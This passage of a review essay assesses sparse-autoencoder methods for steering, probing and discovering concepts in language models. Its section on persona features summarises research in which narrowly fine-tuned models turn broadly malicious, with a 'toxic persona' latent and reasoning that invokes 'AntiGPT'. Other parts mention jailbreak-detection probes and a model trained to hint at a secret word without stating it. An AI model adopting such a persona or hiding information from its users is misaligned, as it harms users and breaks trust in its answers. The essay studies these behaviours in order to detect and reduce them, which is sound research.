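Selecting latents by token confidence reduced the rank correlation between interpretability and steering from 0.298 to 0.082. The two rankings agreed for only 54% of pairs, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the most effective steering latents.

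The correlation could disappear for a simpler reason. Suppose autoencoder A is more interpretable than autoencoder B. In A, 40 of 100 latents have a steering score of 0.5 and the rest score 0, while in B only 20 of 100 score 0.5. Without selection, A averages 0.20 and B averages 0.10, so the more interpretable autoencoder steers better. If we select the best five latents from each, both average 0.5. In this example, interpretability still predicts how many useful latents an autoencoder has, but not how good the best few are.

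The steering score also now comes from a small selected set of latents, possibly just one or a few, while the interpretability score is still averaged over the whole autoencoder. The selected latents could be unusually easy or hard to understand, and that average wouldn't show it. Small sets also make the steering scores noisier, which weakens any correlation.

The result is still useful to someone choosing an autoencoder for steering, because it shows that an autoencoder's average interpretability barely predicts how well its best latents will steer. To test whether more interpretable latents steer better when their effects are equally strong, researchers would need to compare the interpretability and steering scores of the selected latents themselves.

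### What steering does to the rest of the answer

Steering can harm the rest of an answer even when it scores well. Turning a latent up further usually makes the concept more prominent, but Wu and colleagues found it also makes the model follow the instruction less well, so researchers tune the strength. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with latents as controlled damage to the model. They think it is less useful in products than in research, where it can test whether a latent's name is right.

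AxBench would miss some of this damage. In the version of the judge's instructions that Arad and colleagues used, the rating for following the instruction depends only on whether the response is on the same topic as the instruction, regardless of coherence or informativeness. A false answer can therefore get full marks on that rating. In one of Jørgensen and Hansen's tests, the user asked for the third verse of a Rick Astley song. With a Formula 1 latent turned up, the model made up lyrics about pole position and the starting grid. The judge gave this 1 on every rating, so its overall score was 1, well above the average of any autoencoder in the tables above.

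For the same reason, the instruction ratings that Wang and colleagues report are only mildly reassuring. The ratings stayed between about 1.5 and 2 whether or not the researchers selected latents, so the selected latents didn't pull answers off topic much more than the others did. But the ratings are weak evidence of whether the answers were correct.

The judge can also score answers too low. Jørgensen and Hansen amplified a latent for ornithology and asked the model for the history of Walt Disney. The model described Disney as a plain, mousy-looking bird who grew up among finches and sparrows, and the judge gave it 0 for the concept. With a latent for Spain amplified, the model wrote a Spanish comment in a piece of code and also got 0. Since a single 0 makes the whole score 0, such mistakes could noticeably lower an average. In a small trial, Danish students tended to give somewhat higher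 ratings than the judge on some scales, but the researchers found no clear evidence that it favoured one steering method over another.

Steering can change behaviour it was not meant to change, and these side effects need separate tests. Anthropic made an early attempt at such tests in 2024, when its researchers used latents to strengthen or weaken a model's social and political biases. Arad and colleagues cite that study as evidence that knowing what activates a latent is not enough to fully predict its effect on the output. If a latent named for one bias also changes another, the steering would look successful in a test that measures only the first.

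### Concepts built into a language model

All these methods look for concepts in models that weren't trained to use them. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) instead built concepts into Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that generates text by filling in masked tokens in blocks.

Some of its concepts are known from the start. The researchers extracted hundreds of millions of tags from documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, and trained an annotator to mark where these occur in over a trillion tokens. The known concepts therefore depend on annotations, although a model supplied most of them. The model also learns unknown concepts, without annotations, to represent what the known ones leave out.

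The concepts sit between the main network and the final layer that scores each possible token. Their contributions add up, so the final activation has the form

*h* = *a*₁*e*₁ + *a*₂*e*₂ + … + *r*,

where *e*ᵢ is the direction of concept *i*, *a*ᵢ is its strength and *r* is whatever the concepts don't capture. The score for a token *y* is the dot product *h*·*w*, where *w* is that token's vector in the final layer. If someone raises a concept's strength by 2, the token's score changes by exactly 2*eᵢ*·*w*.

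Since no layers come between the concepts and the token scores, anyone can calculate in advance how changing a concept will immediately affect those scores. The effect on a whole answer is harder to predict, because each new token depends on the ones before it. The calculation can also show that a concept has the wrong name, for example if a direction named "legal language" mostly raises the scores of words about money, but it doesn't correct the name.

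Building in the concepts reduced performance only slightly. Steerling-8B's average benchmark results were within about 10% of those of similar open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Madsen and colleagues found that larger versions predicted the known concepts more accurately and relied more on concepts and less on the remainder *r*. A smaller remainder should help with steering, since *r* can carry information about a concept that remains after the concept is edited.

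A model with both kinds of concept also allows a fairer test of the original assumption. Researchers can steer the same model with concepts it learned from annotations and with concepts it discovered by itself, so differences between models or layers can't explain the result. They would still have to compare concepts that are about equally common and have equally large effects on the token scores. Otherwise the annotated concepts might steer better because the model saw more examples of them, not because people can interpret them.

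## Using discovery when nobody knows which concept to look for

Anyone who steers a model towards baseball, or checks whether a text mentions it, already knows which concept to look for. They can write a prompt or collect examples, so discovery has to compete with methods that learn from annotations. Discovery should be more useful when nobody knows which concept matters.

### Concepts as inputs and concepts as answers

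Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use this difference to explain why sparse autoencoders have failed in some studies and succeeded in others. The autoencoders have mostly done worse than simpler methods when someone specifies the concept beforehand, as in detecting a concept, steering towards it (the AxBench task) or erasing a model's knowledge of it. They have done better when the concept is the answer to a question, such as which properties of a headline predict how many people click on it. Calling such a concept "unknown" means only that its role is unknown, since a researcher may understand what surprise is without knowing that it attracts clicks.

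The autoencoder's reconstruction loses some of the information in the activation, which puts it at a disadvantage when the concept is already known. It is more useful when the concept is unknown, because it supplies a list of candidate concepts that is short enough to search but varied enough to contain unexpected answers. Peng and colleagues cite work by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, who used a close relative of sparse autoencoders to study how a model writes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it" and the second in "rabbit". As soon as the model had finished the first line, units for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active. This suggested that the model had planned the rhyme in advance, whereas a unit for animals in general would have been much weaker evidence. Further interventions confirmed that the model had planned the rhyme.

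An unreliable latent can also be useful for discovery, because researchers can stop using it once they have an idea from it. Suppose 200 of 1,000 headlines express surprise and get 12 clicks each on average, while the others get 10. A latent that is active on only half of the surprising headlines, and on no others, detects surprise poorly, but the headlines that activate it still average 12 clicks, compared with about 10.2 for the rest. Someone who names the latent "surprise" can then annotate all 1,000 headlines and find the true difference of 2 clicks.

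This check catches false ideas but can't recover ideas the dictionary misses. If no latent responds to surprise, nobody will think to annotate it, and Templeton and colleagues found that even large dictionaries lack latents for many rare concepts. The argument also doesn't show that a dictionary is the best source of ideas, which would require comparing it with other sources. Peng and colleagues acknowledge another objection, that the most important problems may involve concepts people already know.

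### Probes on known concepts

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods for detecting known concepts. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on a front page. For each task, they found the 16 or 128 autoencoder latents whose average activations differed most between the two classes, and trained a linear classifier on them. The simpler methods, which included an ordinary linear probe and a small neural network, used the activations of Gemma-2-9B directly.

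To avoid favoring a method that did well on the test data by luck, the researchers used separate validation data to choose the best method for each task. They did this first without the autoencoder probes as an option, then with them. With plenty of balanced training data, the autoencoder probes were chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, but average test performance was slightly lower than when they were not an option.

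On average, autoencoders gave no meaningful advantage when the researchers cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class rare, or flipped up to half the annotations. These harder conditions might be expected to favor autoencoders, since a classifier that uses only a few meaningful concepts has fewer ways to pick up accidental patterns. Autoencoders also often did worse than a linear probe on eight tasks in which the test texts differed systematically from the training texts. One latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an ROC-AUC of 0.99, but it scored only 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French, and it did not respond to the French phrase at all.

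An earlier study had found a small advantage for autoencoder probes that use each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues at first saw the same thing, with this method raising the autoencoders' share of wins from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the competing probes still read only the last token. When the researchers added a baseline probe that could also draw on the whole text, the share fell to 8.7%. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they write that promising results for autoencoders kept disappearing once they found a strong enough baseline.

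Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind got a similar result in 2025 on the practically important task of detecting whether a user wants help with something harmful. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. The test prompts included jailbreaks (wording designed to get around a model's safeguards) that were not in the training data. Some harmless prompts quoted a harmful request but asked only for, say, synonyms of its key words.

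A linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new kinds of prompts. No single latent could fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 latents fit the training data and did well on similar prompts, but did clearly worse on the new kinds. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed about half the gap. Linear probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction also did worse on the new prompts, so the autoencoder had probably discarded relevant information. Partly because of these results, the team made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

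Marks, who helped develop one of the methods below, disputes part of this interpretation. He argues that even a perfect dictionary might not make a classifier generalise better, so the experiment may mainly test whether classifiers benefit from using few concepts. He thinks a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the latents to decide which ones a classifier may rely on.

### Finding flaws in a dataset

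The same two studies also found a use for autoencoders even when other methods classify better. Smith and colleagues examined the latents their probes relied on and noticed that harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. They removed these differences before the comparison. This may have helped the linear probes too, which could otherwise have learned the formatting instead of the intent.

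Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of texts by people and by a language model. A latent that responded mainly to punctuation separated the two with an ROC-AUC of 0.82, because the machine-written texts were more likely to end in a full stop. An ordinary linear probe revealed the same flaw when the researchers ran it over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation. Nobody had annotated the punctuation for either method, so discovering an unexpected cue doesn't necessarily require a dictionary. However, a dictionary separates cues that a single probe would combine.

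In another case, the latent had a clearer advantage. It seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences, but its activations didn't match many of the annotations in a standard grammar dataset. The researchers used three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority vote differed from 25% of the annotations. On those disputed sentences, the latent matched the majority vote far more often than a linear probe did. The autoencoder had learned its directions without annotations, so unlike the probe, it hadn't been trained on the faulty ones. However, the probe had also flagged many of the doubtful annotations, and the majority vote may itself be wrong in places.

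In all these cases, a person or a language model still had to interpret the latents, and a person had to recognise that full stops or brackets were a flaw rather than part of the task.

### Removing a cue that nobody annotated

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) builds an extreme version of the husky-and-wolf problem from short biographies of professors and nurses in which gender perfectly predicts profession. A classifier can fit this training data equally well by learning either profession or gender.

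Their method, SHIFT, estimates which latents most affect the classifier's answers. A person inspects these latents and decides which are irrelevant to the task, and the researchers ablate the irrelevant ones. They can then retrain the classifier on the same biased data. In the table, "worst group" means the combination of gender and profession that the classifier got wrong most often.

| Classifier | Correct profession | Answer matches gender | Correct in worst group |
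|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck baseline | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

With retraining, SHIFT did about as well overall as a classifier trained on data in which gender didn't predict profession. But gender is an unusually easy cue to remove from biographies, because words like "she" and "Mr" reveal it. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* reports that 10 of the 55 ablated latents came directly after the step that turns each token into a vector, before the model has used any context. Ablating only these 10 gave 85.6% accuracy, with 72.3% in the worst group, compared with 84% and 58.5% when only the other 45 were ablated.

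A much simpler method, deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biased training texts, also worked. It gave 93.7% accuracy, with 89.2% in the worst group, using an earlier layer of the model than SHIFT had. In the same layer as SHIFT, it reached 86.5%, slightly below SHIFT without retraining. Word deletion can therefore match SHIFT if one is free to choose the layer.

Marks accepts that the result makes him less confident that SHIFT would work on harder cues. He isn't sure the method is useful for discovering a cue, but he still argues that its main advantage is letting people remove a cue they already know about without data that separates it from the right answer. For a cue like "what the human wants to hear", there may be no list of words to delete and no easy way to collect such data. One reply questioned whether this would happen often in practice, since people could put the same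 effort into creating the data.

SHIFT therefore replaces annotations of thousands of biographies with a person's judgment of a few dozen latents, which is much less work but still supervision. The researchers had also planted the gender cue themselves, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a reviewer would recognise a cue that nobody expected.

### Personas in a misaligned model

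The strongest example from an AI developer comes from OpenAI. Earlier research had found that training GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect with bad advice on health, law, car repairs and other subjects. Concepts like "insecure code" or "bad car advice" don't explain why the model would then suggest robbing a bank, so the researchers searched for others:

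1. They trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer.
2. They ran GPT-4o on 44 test questions before and after the harmful training, and kept the 1,000 latents whose average activation rose most.
3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these and had a language model grade the answers for malicious or unethical content. They kept the ten latents that produced the most, adjusting the strength so that at most 10% of the answers were incoherent.
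4. They examined the texts that activated these ten most strongly and named them.

The latent with the strongest effect, which the researchers called the "toxic persona" latent, responds to toxic speech by morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks that ask a model to play such a character. Several of the others respond to sarcasm. Steering against these latents reduced misalignment in the models that had received the harmful training. This result is more informative than the effect on the original model, which was bound to look large because the researchers had selected the latents for making that model worse.

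The toxic persona latent also gave an early warning of misalignment. Its activation rose substantially when only 5% of the training data was insecure code or incorrect health advice, although the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared only when the share of incorrect data reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The change in this latent's activation perfectly separated aligned from misaligned models in the main comparison.

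An automated grader picked the ten latents from the list. But the grader needed a definition of misalignment and questions that brought it out, so the researchers already knew which behaviour they were trying to explain. Wang and colleagues point this out, and add that a short, narrow training run makes the relevant change easier to spot. When they ranked latents using only the training data, without the 44 questions, the toxic persona and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100. Someone would then have had to read through all 100 and work out which were concerning.

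The researchers write that they made faster progress with autoencoders than with simpler methods, but they are describing their experience and did not measure the difference. When they trained the reasoning model o3-mini to give bad answers, its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" or "AntiGPT". They could have got the persona explanation from reading that reasoning, without a dictionary, but they would not have had a direction to steer with.

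A follow-up, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (August 2026), depends more on human choice. The researchers ranked latents by how much their activation changed and, for each type of harmful training, kept the 200 with the largest increases and the 200 with the largest decreases. They then chose among these by hand, favouring those whose names mentioned jailbreaks, toxic content, deception or sarcasm. The earlier study had already linked such concepts to misalignment, so the search was partly for known concepts.

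### Hypotheses about text

HypotheSAEs, a method by Movva and colleagues, uses concept discovery to learn about the world instead of about a model. As Peng and colleagues describe it, the researchers train an autoencoder on vectors that each represent a whole text, find the latents that best predict some outcome, and have a language model name them. Each name becomes a hypothesis, such as "headlines about protests get more clicks". When the texts were speeches in the US Congress and the outcome was the speaker's party, one of the latents responded to criticism of Congress for failing to act.

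Researchers test a hypothesis by annotating texts for the named concept and checking whether the concept predicts the outcome. This also guards against the naming errors described earlier, since a wrong name will usually fail the test. If they test 20 candidates at a 5% significance threshold, on average one would pass by chance even if none were true, so they need new texts and a stricter threshold.

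According to Peng and colleagues, the method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than several alternatives, and people rated its hypotheses as more helpful. The alternatives included asking a language model directly, counting words and phrases, and using the same text vectors without an autoencoder. The last comparison is the most relevant because it isolates what the dictionary adds. The same five researchers created HypotheSAEs and made the case for discovery in *Position*, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

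This method uses click counts or party affiliations to identify the useful concept, so nobody has to pick it. These data are also a form of supervision, but they record the outcome rather than the concept, and many datasets already include them. In separate work, Movva and colleagues used sparse autoencoders in a similar way to study human ratings of language models' answers. Developers use such ratings to train models. They found that raters often preferred toxic answers and tended to reject answers that emphasised environmental sustainability. A developer who tested only a prepared list of concepts could easily miss such preferences.

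### Searching stored activations instead

Balasubramanian and Feizi (July 2026) asked in *Retrieval is Enough* whether a trained dictionary finds anything that searching the data directly would not. They stored 26 million activations from about 3,900 documents, each with the surrounding text. Their system, HARP, gives a language model an activation to explain and lets it look up the most similar stored ones. If the retrieved texts are all about music, the model averages their activations into a "music" direction, removes that direction from the original activation, and searches again. It accepts the concept if music has disappeared from the new results, then looks for the next one.

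The researchers averaged the activations over each of 400 passages, half from summaries of US bills and half from Wikipedia, and asked for five concepts per passage. A language model judged the answers on coverage and importance. Coverage measures how many of the passage's main concepts appear in the list, and importance measures how central each listed concept is to the passage. If a passage is about fishing, taxes and Alaska, the list "fishing, fish, boats" has poor coverage even though "fishing" is important. Repeated concepts received no extra credit for importance.

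HARP's coverage was 1.6 to 1.9 times that of either a public sparse autoencoder or an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations. The comparison somewhat favours HARP, though. The stored documents at first included too little legal text to explain the bills, so the researchers added more. This needed no retraining, which is an advantage of HARP, but it means the researchers adapted HARP to the test without adapting the autoencoder. HARP's instructions also listed examples of suitable concepts, such as "Education" and "Castles", and asked for concepts at that level of generality. No person chose the final concepts, but the examples guided what kind of concept HARP looked for.

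Coverage and importance also measure only how well a method recovers what a passage is about. Someone could learn that by reading the passage, and knowing it doesn't tell us which concepts the model uses.

Another of their tests is closer to a real search for something unknown. It used 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word, such as "ship", without ever saying it. Each method had to guess the word from a single activation, and close guesses, such as "fire" for "flame", also counted. The activation oracle succeeded 80% of the time and the autoencoder 51%. HARP succeeded 73% of the time and needed only one search.

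This result goes against a broad version of Peng and colleagues' claim, because here the concept was the answer to the question and the autoencoder still came last. However, the experiment tested the whole procedure. A small language model had to guess the word from the names of 20 latents, so finding the right latent would not have helped if its name was poor.

### Styles that people would have asked for

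Mallavarapu and Gu's method (September 2026) also needs no dictionary. It names the styles along the two principal components with the most variation, so nobody has to pick styles from a list. In the human study described earlier, 72.8% of the names matched a style control that people had asked for.

The method's recall, the share of people's requests that it found, was 43.6%. People asked for 3.9 controls per prompt on average, so two components could not cover them all. Based on how many controls each person requested for each prompt, the highest possible recall was about 51.7%, and the method came fairly close to it.

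The precision figure is less reliable because it depends on how similar two words must be to count as a match. At the researchers' chosen threshold, precision averaged 72.8% over nine runs. In a single run, 62.5% of names matched at that threshold, 35% at a much stricter one and 25% when the words had to be identical. A useful baseline would be to offer the same two controls, such as formality and humour, for every prompt. If those matched people's requests nearly as often, the method would have found little that was specific to each prompt.

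Matching requests is also an odd way to test discovery, because people could have named in advance any style they ask for without prompting. The researchers say that in early experiments, directions learned from contrasting examples steered more strongly than the discovered ones. A discovered style would also count as an error if nobody had thought of it, even if people would have liked it once they saw it. To measure how often discovery finds such styles, one could show people the discovered controls after they had made their own lists and ask which ones they would add.
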